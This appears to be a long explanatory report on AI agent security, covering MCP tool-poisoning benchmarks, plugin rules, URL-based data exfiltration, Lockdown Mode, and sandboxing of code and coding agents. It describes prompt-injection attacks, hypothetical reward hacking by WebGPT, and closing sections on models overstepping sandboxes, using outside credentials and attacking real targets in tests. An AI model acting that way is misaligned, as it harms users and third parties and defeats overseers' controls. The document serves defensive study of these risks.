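Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, detecting changes by comparing each description with a stored fingerprint of the approved version, and controlling data flow between servers. It also recommended its own security products, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. It demonstrated the attacks on only one product and did not measure how often they would work elsewhere.

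Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) provided that measure in *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each with an ordinary user request and a poisoned tool. They added the poisoned tool's description to the list of genuine tools and recorded which call the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do the harm, for example by reading a private file.

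The attacks succeeded an average of 36.5% of the time across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Attacks that changed a detail of the user's request, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that tried to make the model do something unrelated. The models hardly ever recognised the danger, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden instruction. In about a fifth of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, so the success rate understates how often the descriptions influenced the models.

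Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results only partly support this. The smallest Qwen3 model in the test was tricked 14.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning off and 41.8% with it on. But the next larger Qwen3 model, also with reasoning on, was tricked only 27.1% of the time, and the largest did better than the second largest.

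More recent results make the link with capability look weaker still. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) found Claude Opus 4.8 vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests (1.5%) and Amazon's Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). None of the frameworks (software kits for building agents) it tested had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning, so a developer's choice of model mattered most.

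Newer models reduce the success of some attacks more than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer tools to a visiting agent. In three tests of attacks that relied on misleading descriptions, the average success rate fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17% with a newer generation of models. Two attacks that exploited the way sites register their tools still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

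A platform could also have a second model scan descriptions before the main model reads them. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested a guard model that did this and could remove a suspicious tool from the list. The guard model and a scan of the user's request together cut the average success rate of eight kinds of attack from 80.6% to 41.2%.

Scanning was less effective than that average suggests against two of the eight attacks, which resembled the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs described. In one, a tool's description altered the details of the user's request, and in the other it made the model call tools that the task did not need. Across the four models tested, scanning changed the attacks' success rate from 55% to 60% for altered details and from 75% to 70% for unnecessary calls. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so differences of five points mean little.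 The scanners did much better against some other attacks, such as a server that changed its tools after the start.

### OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the current requirements for its directory, cover most of what the researchers found in 2023. The table pairs the 2023 cases with the rules that now apply.

| Risk seen in 2023 | Rule in 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A description changes unrelated answers (AMZPRO) | Plugins must stay within the task the user authorised, and their descriptions must not override the platform's instructions | Policy and review |
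| A plugin claims a whole topic (Expedia) | Descriptions must not steer the model's choice between plugins or encourage use beyond what the user wants | Policy and review |
| A plugin attracts requests meant for another service (Lexi Shopper) | Descriptions must match what the tool does, and a plugin must not be mainly an unofficial connector to someone else's service | Policy and review |
| A plugin receives the whole conversation (PDF Exporter) | Tools must not request the full conversation history | Policy and review, with the requested fields visible in the schema |
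| A plugin asks for passwords or keys (ChatSSHPlug) | Plugins must not collect login credentials | Policy and review |
| A plugin copies another (Upskillr) | No copycat designs or impersonation | Policy and review, after OpenAI verifies the developer's identity |

The rule that addresses the Expedia case also covers shadowing. It applies to any text the model can read, including titles and annotations, and bans attempts to influence which plugins the model selects or how it uses other plugins. The guidelines also ban using descriptions to obtain secrets or conceal what a plugin does, and encoding a banned instruction does not make it acceptable. A tool also may not instruct the model to call another plugin to finish the tool's job. The adding tool from the Cursor experiments would break several of these rules.

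The rules may be less clear for Lexi Shopper. It did recommend Amazon products, so mentioning Amazon was accurate. OpenAI might reject it today as an unofficial connector, but an approved plugin with an honest description could still attract requests that the user meant for another service. A rule for developers can't entirely prevent this, because the model makes the mistake.

Nearly all of these rules depend on people following them or on OpenAI noticing when they don't. OpenAI scans skills automatically and has an automated check for tool annotations, the labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. For descriptions, the guidelines rely on OpenAI rejecting plugins during review and removing those that later break the rules. They also require developers to list each operation as a separate tool, so that a plugin can't pass review with one vague tool that accepts any command and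 then use it for things OpenAI never examined.

Written rules did not work very well in 2023. Besides the forbidden instructions in AI Agents, Iqbal and colleagues found a plugin in OpenAI's store that charged money against the rules, and another whose description contained the banned words "ChatGPT" and "plugin". Software could easily have caught those two words, but it's much harder to write a program that decides whether a sentence encourages the model to use a plugin too often. OpenAI also had a firmer rule that limited each plugin's communication to its own web domain, which software can enforce just by comparing addresses.

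The rules on data have a similar limit. Developers must request only the fields a task needs, with none added "just in case". The platform's software can check that a call matches the fields the developer declared. But the model fills in those fields, and one meant for a short description of the user's request can hold almost anything.

In 2023, researchers tested a travel plugin called Magic, whose developer had told ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for personal information such as names or email addresses. The researchers mentioned a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked ChatGPT to arrange a trip. ChatGPT included all of these details in its call to Magic, even though the developer had requested less data, as OpenAI's rules now require.

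## The web browser: reading pages without acting on them

OpenAI built the browsing plugin of 2023 itself, so users did not have to trust an outside developer's server, as they did with plugins like Magic. The risk came from the web pages, which anyone could have written. OpenAI's main safeguard was to let the model read pages but not act on them. This prevents many accidents, but private text can still leak, because every request for a page sends some information to the website.

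### WebGPT's ten commands

The read-only design goes back to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI experiment that trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. At each step the model received part of a page as text and replied with one of ten commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage to use later as a reference. None of the commands could fill in a form, and the software ignored anything else the model wrote.

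Nakano and colleagues explained what might go wrong if the model could submit forms. People rated its answers partly by how well the references supported them, and training encouraged whatever earned good ratings. The model might therefore edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer, then cite the article. If it found this strategy by chance, without being shown, reinforcement learning (training by reward) would probably make it more common.

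The WebGPT paper judged the risk from the model itself to be very low. The model could affect the outside world only by sending searches to Bing and following existing links, and it was not capable enough to find a way around those limits. The paper described stronger models as a greater concern, and argued that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities, even during training. OpenAI's agents later got past their network restrictions through a shared package service.

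### What the 2023 limits protected

OpenAI allowed the browsing plugin to send only GET requests, which ask a server for a page. The plugin could not send POST requests, which give the server data to process and which most forms use to place an order or publish a comment. The model could therefore read a hotel's prices but not book a room. Signing in usually involves a form too, so the plugin would normally see only what an anonymous visitor sees. The restriction protected users from mistaken purchases and other people from spam sent through contact forms.

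The protection partly depends on websites following a convention. The HTTP standard defines GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the sender isn't asking the server to change anything. But a server may make changes anyway, according to a passage in the standard that thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes. For example, opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser, and some newsletters unsubscribe a reader as soon as they open a link.

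The plugin found pages through Bing, so OpenAI could rely on Microsoft's work on the reliability of sources and on Bing's "safe mode", which filters out problematic content. This protected users only from pages that Bing recognised as bad. A respectable-looking recipe page containing a prompt injection might well get through the filter. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that people can game search rankings, and that relying on a search engine gives that engine a lot of power over what a model reads.

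OpenAI ran the browser in a service isolated from the rest of its infrastructure. This isolation mainly protected OpenAI and, indirectly, the data it held for other users. It could not separate a page's text from the user's conversation, since the model had to read both.

Several other limits benefited websites. The plugin followed robots.txt, a file in which a website lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone, so users sometimes saw a "click failed" message. Rate limits kept the plugin from sending a site too much traffic. It identified itself as ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI published the network addresses it used, so site operators could recognise and block it.

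Publishers still had reason to complain. Shteriova's *OpenAI Disables ChatGPT's Bing Browser Plugin Due to Abuse* reports that OpenAI switched off the browser during its beta because users who asked for the full text of a page could sometimes get paywalled articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI has also dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt from the documentation. OpenAI now states that because users initiate these page visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

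This argument has some merit because a person opening a page in an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. It seems weaker when one question leads an agent to open dozens of pages. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity takes much the same view as OpenAI, while Anthropic states that all its bots respect the file. Websites now have a better way to identify at least one of OpenAI's tools, its current cloud browser, which signs its requests cryptographically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Anyone could copy the name ChatGPT-User, so it was a less reliable identifier.

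The last of the 2023 measures, visible citations, only helped users check answers. The plugin showed which sites it had visited and cited its sources in the answer. Nakano and colleagues had found references useful because it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But a list of visited sites can't prevent a leak, because by the time a user notices an unfamiliar site on it, that site has already received the request.

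### How much fits in a web address

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. When someone looks up the weather in Lisbon, the address might end in "?city=Lisbon", which the server uses to choose the forecast. The server receives the whole address and often records it in a log. If a prompt injection leads a model to request an address with a line from the user's email in place of the city, the site's owner can read that line in the log. This can happen without the model submitting a form or changing anything on the website.

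A web address can hold a lot of text. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) note in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, an internet standard for a new kind of request, that web software should support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. An unaccented letter or a digit takes one byte. A space usually takes three, because an address can't contain spaces and a three-character code replaces each one. The phrase "dentist on Tuesday" has 16 letters and two spaces, so it takes 16 + 6 = 22 bytes.

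Suppose an average word has five letters and a space after it, which makes eight bytes, and the site's name and other fixed parts of the address take 80 bytes. Then one address has space for

(8,000 − 80) ÷ 8 = 990 words.

A 300-word email would fill less than a third of an 8,000-byte web address. Punctuation and accented letters take up more space, and some servers cut addresses off earlier, but 8,000 bytes is a recommended minimum and many servers may accept more. A model can also send more than one request.

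Reschke and colleagues add that addresses are more likely to end up in logs than the contents of a request. In this respect, the GET requests that OpenAI allowed are less private than the POST requests it ruled out. Such leaks help explain why OpenAI claimed only that the GET-only limit "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks" in 2023.

The request doesn't have to come from a browsing tool. The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, for instance, used the address of an image. Willison reported a less direct case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Displaying those messages could load images whose addresses carried the user's data to an attacker.

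### OpenAI's link protection

OpenAI was slow to close this channel. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, gives a history by the researcher who reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added its first check that December, but the researcher later found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps did not have it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained how it worked the following January in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

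OpenAI gives two reasons why allowing only well-known websites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A short list of allowed sites would also produce so many false alarms that people might learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

OpenAI's check therefore looks at the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

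1. The agent is about to load an address automatically, perhaps to open an article or display an image.
2. The platform looks the address up in an index of public web addresses. OpenAI's crawler builds this index by scanning public pages, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
3. If the exact address is in the index, the agent loads it.
4. If it is not, the platform either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to open it.

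This works because an address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain anything from a user's private conversation. A newspaper article's address will probably be in the index, but the same address with the user's phone number added to the end will not be, even though it leads to the same newspaper. WebGPT had a somewhat similar restriction and could only follow links that already existed.

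Addresses that users type themselves seem to be an exception. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT appears to treat them as safe for the rest of that chat. This is sensible when the user wrote the address, but a user could also paste in a malicious link from a stranger.

The check will also stop some harmless links, such as those to privately shared documents, which are unlikely to appear in an index of public pages. The user then has to decide whether the warning matters, with little information besides the address.

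OpenAI guarantees only that the design prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It explicitly does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general. An agent could load a public page and still follow a prompt injection on it, perhaps by recommending a bad product.

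Even the one guarantee has a small gap, because which public pages an agent opens can still reveal a little about a conversation. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the design. The blog suggests making such leaks harder by storing pages for a few minutes or by not letting an agent request the same address repeatedly. The researcher also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature. This seems the more serious concern, given what happened with the Mac app. Still, the researcher considers the new design a significant improvement, and small leaks are much less useful to an attacker than leaks of 990 words at a time.

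Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links found in pages it had already fetched, in response to an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. This rule is simple to enforce, but it is blunter than OpenAI's index because it also prevents the tool from opening an article listed on a newspaper's front page, which the index would usually allow.

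Outside evidence on how well ChatGPT's protections work together is limited. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether text in outside content could make a model reveal a secret it had been told to protect. The model leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it outside the ChatGPT product. ChatGPT itself kept the secret in all 48 valid trials. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they did not credit any particular safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

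### Lockdown Mode

Link protection checks live requests one at a time, whereas Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, prevents most of them. OpenAI launched it for several plans for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds. Browsing then sends no requests outside OpenAI's network, so none reach an attacker's server, whatever address the model writes.

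Lockdown Mode disables Agent Mode and Deep Research, which carry out long tasks on the web. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Code that users create in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't use the network. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live connections to outside services and write actions in apps when these conflict with its protections. Shopping agents are unavailable too. Users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations.

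OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people. It intended it for executives and security teams at prominent organisations, though anyone with sensitive material might want it for a while. The setting barely affects a lawyer who uploads confidential contracts for a summary, but it makes ChatGPT nearly useless for checking whether tonight's train is running, because a cached page may be hours or days old. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful with the setting on.

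OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning that software applies them the same way every time, so no wording on a web page can switch live browsing back on. They are also less flexible than a model's judgment. A model may be able to distinguish a florist's order form that the user wanted from a similar form on another site that the user did not want, but Lockdown Mode blocks both.

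The deterministic part covers less than the name may suggest. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists several things it leaves alone:

- A prompt injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the answer. The lawyer's contracts would be much less likely to leak, but the summary could be wrong.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, apps do not switch off automatically. Administrators choose which ones to allow, and OpenAI advises them against write actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see.
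- Network access in Codex stays as it was.
- Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat.

OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft. It lists the remaining apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques as possible risks.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for risky features that stay on. Each label marks a feature with dangers, usually prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and explains those dangers. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced. One labeled feature is Codex's network access. Developers can choose which websites and kinds of request to allow, so they can still limit Codex to GET requests.

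The labels leave the decision to the user and don't block anything. They also leave the user with some of the legal risk, because OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that labelled features come without the company's standard warranties. A developer who understands prompt injection may find the label a useful reminder, but it is less clear what other users can do with a warning about a problem the industry hasn't solved.

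### Browsers that click, sign in and buy

Most of OpenAI's current browser tools are no longer read-only. ChatGPT can fill out forms in Chrome (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser*), and the browser built into its desktop app supports passwords, downloads and extensions (OpenAI, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*).

The limits on ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, loosened quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advised users to keep to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment, although ChatGPT could already use public forms to ask businesses for quotes. By August, the browser stayed signed in to websites between visits, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reported that on 2 December, dots, OpenAI's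 agents that keep working between chats, became able to sign in with a user's saved passwords.

OpenAI replaced the read-only rule with narrower limits. The limits in the table come from Xcelcor's report, the current version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, which covers the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

| Limit | Where it applies | What can still go wrong |
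|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT asks before opening a new website (the default) | Cloud browser | The user may approve a bad site |
| ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe (optional) | Cloud browser | The model may misjudge the address |
| The password goes to the website without passing through the model | Dots, when using 1Password | The dot stays signed in until the session expires |
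| The user must take over for the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money | Dots | Less sensitive mistakes can still be costly |
| The agent can't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions | Atlas | The agent can still click buttons on websites |
| The agent pauses on certain sensitive sites until the user is watching | Atlas | The user may not notice a mistake |

Even when ChatGPT has permission to visit a site, it is supposed to ask separately before taking consequential actions there, such as purchases. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can write, and a separate check before a dot acts.

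Software can enforce a limit such as hiding the password from the model, because a model can't reveal a password it never received. But most of what people want to protect is in the account, which the model can read and use once it has signed in. Signing in therefore makes reading more dangerous too. In 2023 a prompt injection could steal what was in the conversation or what another plugin could fetch, but the browser loaded only public pages. A signed-in browser can open the user's messages or medical records with an ordinary GET request.

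Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally prevents a script on one site from reading a page from another. AI agents weaken this separation because the model reads text from both sites and can carry it from one to the other. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates real attacks of this kind, including data theft. It does not name the products because the affected companies declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's were among them.

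Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. A strict version would stop an agent from copying text from the user's mailbox into a stranger's website. It would also stop the agent from copying a flight number from a confirmation email to check the user in on the airline's site, so the browser would need a way to allow transfers the user wants.

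## Running code in a sandbox

The browser plugin's risk came from fetching text that strangers had written. OpenAI's other in-house plugin of 2023, the code interpreter, was risky because it ran programs that the model had just written and nobody had checked. OpenAI let the model write almost any Python program but restricted the environment it ran in.

The programs are useful because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. For example, a model multiplying 48,367 by 92,581 in plain text writes the answer a few digits at a time. The first digit is easy, since rounding shows that the answer is about 4.5 billion, and the last digit must be 7 because 7 × 1 = 7. The middle digits depend on up to 25 small multiplications and their carries, and a model that gets one of them wrong will still write a plausible ten-digit number. One line of Python gives the correct answer, 4,477,865,227, every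 time.

Current models usually get a single multiplication like this right if they work through the steps, but longer jobs give them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a shop owner wants the total of 20,000 sales, and the model adds each one correctly 99.99% of the time. The chance that it adds the whole column without a mistake is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%. A Python program adds the last sale as reliably as the first, but the total will still be wrong if the model misreads which column holds the prices and has the program add up a different one.

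### The limits of 2023

OpenAI said in general terms that its restrictions were meant to keep the model's code from having "unintended side-effects in the real world". Each restriction addresses a fairly specific harm while still allowing some activity inside the sandbox.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | What a program can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Reading or damaging OpenAI's systems or other users' files | Read, change or delete the files the user uploaded |
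| Firewall | Attacking other computers on the same network | Interfere with other programs in the same sandbox |
| Temporary disk | Leaving private or harmful files behind for good | Leave files that affect the rest of the conversation |
| Session time limit | Running forever after the user has gone | Do its damage before the time is up |
| Resource limits | Slowing the service for everyone else | Use up the session's own allowance and fail halfway |
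| No internet access | Sending files to a stranger or attacking a website | Print private data into the conversation |

The session lasted as long as the chat, up to the time limit, and later programs could build on earlier ones. A user could ask for a cleaned-up table and then a chart of it, but a mistake in the cleaning would carry over into the chart.

*Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an account of exploring the sandbox in 2024, found two processors and one gigabyte of memory, less than most phones have. It also found a note in which OpenAI told users that it expected them to look around and change files, so OpenAI evidently did not depend on keeping the inside of the sandbox secret.

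The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had already taken some countermeasures. It seems safest to assume that a program can read anything left in its sandbox.

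A sandbox's safety also depends on who shares it. In 2024, Embrace The Red found that the code interpreter gave each user a separate workspace but shared it among all the GPTs that person used, even those made by different developers. The creator of a malicious GPT could therefore steal or overwrite files from the user's other conversations. Later versions started each chat with an empty workspace.

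The sandbox doesn't confine a program's results either. Users can download the files the program creates, and a harmful file then opens on their own computer. Anything the program prints goes back into the model's context, so a prompt injection in an uploaded spreadsheet could lead the model to send the spreadsheet's figures out through a mail plugin, even though the sandbox has no internet access.

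### Three ways to build the wall

The strength of a sandbox depends partly on what its programs share with the host, the computer they run on. An important example is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or use the network.

Operating-system restrictions are the lightest kind of sandbox. The program runs directly on the user's system, under the user's account, and the kernel blocks certain requests, such as writing outside one folder. The program starts immediately and can use any software already installed. But it shares almost everything with the host, including the kernel and any file the rules don't cover, so a forgotten rule exposes the user's real files.

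A container gives a program its own set of files, its own list of running programs and usually its own network connection. The user's photographs, for example, don't appear inside the container unless someone adds them. But the container shares the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a program inside affect the host or its other containers.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. It shares the host's physical processor and memory, and the software that divides them up. A program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only that machine, and needs a second flaw, in the software around it, to reach the host. Virtual machines take more memory than containers and used to start slowly, but lightweight ones leave out most of the imitated hardware and can start in under a second. gVisor is a compromise that handles most of a container's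 kernel requests in a separate program, so fewer reach the real kernel.

A company that runs code for millions of strangers has good reason to pay for virtual machines, while a developer who wants an agent to use the tools on their laptop may accept the weaker isolation of operating-system restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved its high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation after several incidents in testing. Stronger isolation only helps prevent programs from breaking out of the sandbox. If someone copies a password into a virtual machine with internet access, a program inside can send the password out without escaping the virtual machine.

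### Coding agents on the user's own computer

A coding agent has to read and edit a whole project and run its tests, often on a developer's own laptop, so an empty sandbox with an uploaded file is not enough. Programs on the laptop normally run with the developer's permissions, so an agent without a sandbox could read their tax returns or delete their photographs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that in September 2025 the Windows version of OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox, which left a choice between giving the agent free access and restricting it so heavily that it would be much less useful.

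Codex now has local restrictions on Windows, macOS and Linux. By default, the operating system typically limits the agent to the current project and the network is off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. One lets the agent's commands read files but not change them. Another also allows changes inside the project and the system's temporary folders. The last, "danger-full-access", removes the local sandbox. OpenAI's own internal settings permit only the read-only and project-editing modes, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

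A project folder may itself contain secrets, such as a file with the password to a customer database. OpenAI lets developers mark particular files as unreadable while the agent edits everything else. A program then can't read the password and leak it, but the developer has to remember to mark the file.

UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* use an example attack to show how the different limits work together. A developer asks an agent to review a change that a stranger has proposed to a project. The stranger has put a comment in the code telling AI reviewers to upload the developer's private login key to a website.

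- A saved copy of the project does nothing here, because restoring files can't un-send a key.
- An approval prompt displays the upload command, which helps if the developer actually reads it.
- A limit on files keeps the agent from reading the key, which is stored outside the project.
- A limit on the network keeps the agent from reaching the unapproved website.

Either the file limit or the network limit would stop this attack on its own, but it is worth having both because each covers cases the other misses. A file limit wouldn't protect a key saved inside the project, and a network limit wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the developer's work.

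In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which developers had to switch on. It used operating-system restrictions and limited access to both files and the network. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's computers, the developer's real login for GitHub, a service that stores code, stayed outside the sandbox. A separate program checked each request to GitHub and added the login only when forwarding it. The agent could therefore save its work to the project without having access to the login.

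Developers can also set rules for Claude Code's individual actions. UT Austin recommends letting the agent read and edit project files freely, since a developer can see and undo the edits, but requiring it to ask before publishing code or installing a package. None of these limits on files and networks can guarantee safety from a malicious plugin that the developer has installed in the agent and given its own permissions.

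### Opening the network

Code running in a sandbox without internet access can't look up today's exchange rate or install packages, the ready-made code that most software projects depend on. This seriously limits a coding agent, because many projects won't start without their packages.

Codex's cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages, partly avoids this by splitting the job into two phases. The set-up phase has network access and installs what the project needs. The agent then works offline by default. Passwords needed only to download private packages can be removed before the agent starts. The drawback is that the agent can't download another package if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

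Developers who find this too restrictive can turn on internet access for the agent itself. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points for the list of permitted domains: an empty list, a ready-made list of sites that supply common packages, or the whole internet. Developers can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

Willison gives an example of an attack these settings can prevent. A developer asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report includes a command that supposedly demonstrates the problem but would send the developer's latest code to an outside website. Turning off the network blocks the upload. A list of permitted domains blocks it unless that website is on the list, and the restriction on methods blocks it even then, because the command uses POST. Willison considered OpenAI's approach sensible, particularly because internet access is off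 by default.

A list of permitted domains protects data only if the sites on it are safe. A project may need a code-hosting service, but an attacker can open an account there and wait for data to be uploaded to it. Restricting the HTTP methods blocks most such uploads. Data can still leak through web addresses, as it did with the browsing plugin, if the attacker can see the requests that a permitted site receives.

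Encryption makes the restriction on methods harder to apply. Codex on a laptop can send its traffic through a proxy, a program that checks requests on their way out. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that passes it along unopened can detect which site the agent is contacting but not whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce the restriction, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic or refuse it. *Codex CLI Network Proxy (2026)* notes that Codex's read-only network mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying connections, because the proxy can't inspect SOCKS5 traffic.

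According to OpenAI, Codex applies its destination rules to scripts and to any other programs that a command starts. This is better than approving commands by name, the weakness behind Claude Code's exemption for ping. But turning on network access for local commands does not apply a list of domains. The developer also has to enable a separate proxy feature, which would be easy to forget.

When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows the network destinations it expects the agent to need, blocks some others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, is slightly more open by default. *Customize the agent firewall* describes a default list of allowed destinations that includes GitHub's own services and sites for downloading packages, so the agent can install what it needs without anyone changing a setting.

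ChatGPT's sandbox has also become less isolated. By January 2026, it could install packages and download files from a web address, as *ChatGPT Containers Now Support Bash, Package Management, and File Downloads* describes. Someone who wants a chart of public health statistics no longer has to find the file, save it and upload it. But the sandbox now takes in material the user didn't choose. A downloaded file may contain a prompt injection, and a package is code written by a stranger that runs with the same access as the model's own code. The service that delivers packages can also become a way out of the sandbox, as it did for OpenAI's agents.

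### Going too far without an attacker

GitHub cites malicious instructions and "surprising behavior from Copilot" as its two reasons for Copilot's firewall. The second can occur without an attacker. For example, an agent that can't finish a task with the files it has may look for what it needs in places it isn't supposed to access.

In the summer of 2026, several AI tests reached real computer systems. According to Scientific American, the causes differed: OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had left tests connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

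The AISI case is the most informative about the models, because no sandbox barrier had failed. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

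Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found a narrower sort of misbehaviour in the company's own incidents. It concludes that the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been set, though they sometimes tried to abandon it. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

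Anthropic has since tested its models on more ordinary work. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports two evaluations. One placed models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

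The other evaluation, Siren, has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. The model gets a routine software task, and something that would make the task easier, such as a password, is just outside the sandbox. Some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Nothing in the instructions permits the model to leave. All of this runs inside a second, secure sandbox, so a model that escapes the first can't do any real harm.

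杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, lists Siren's three measures: whether the model reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used what was there, and whether it did so without any reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, down from 25.8% for Mythos 5.

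These figures are good evidence of a difference between models, since every model in Siren faced the same scenarios. They don't measure how often agents leave their sandboxes in practice, because Anthropic deliberately made the scenarios tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products. When Anthropic monitored its models' actual work, it found overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and in those cases the models were trying to finish the user's task. Even at that low rate, a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could see dozens of cases daily.

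Some of the improvement may also be specific to this kind of test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED interview in which Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, said that Anthropic had added training on staying within limits and that this could be a major reason for the better scores. Such training is desirable, but it is unclear how the models would behave at a boundary unlike those they practised on.

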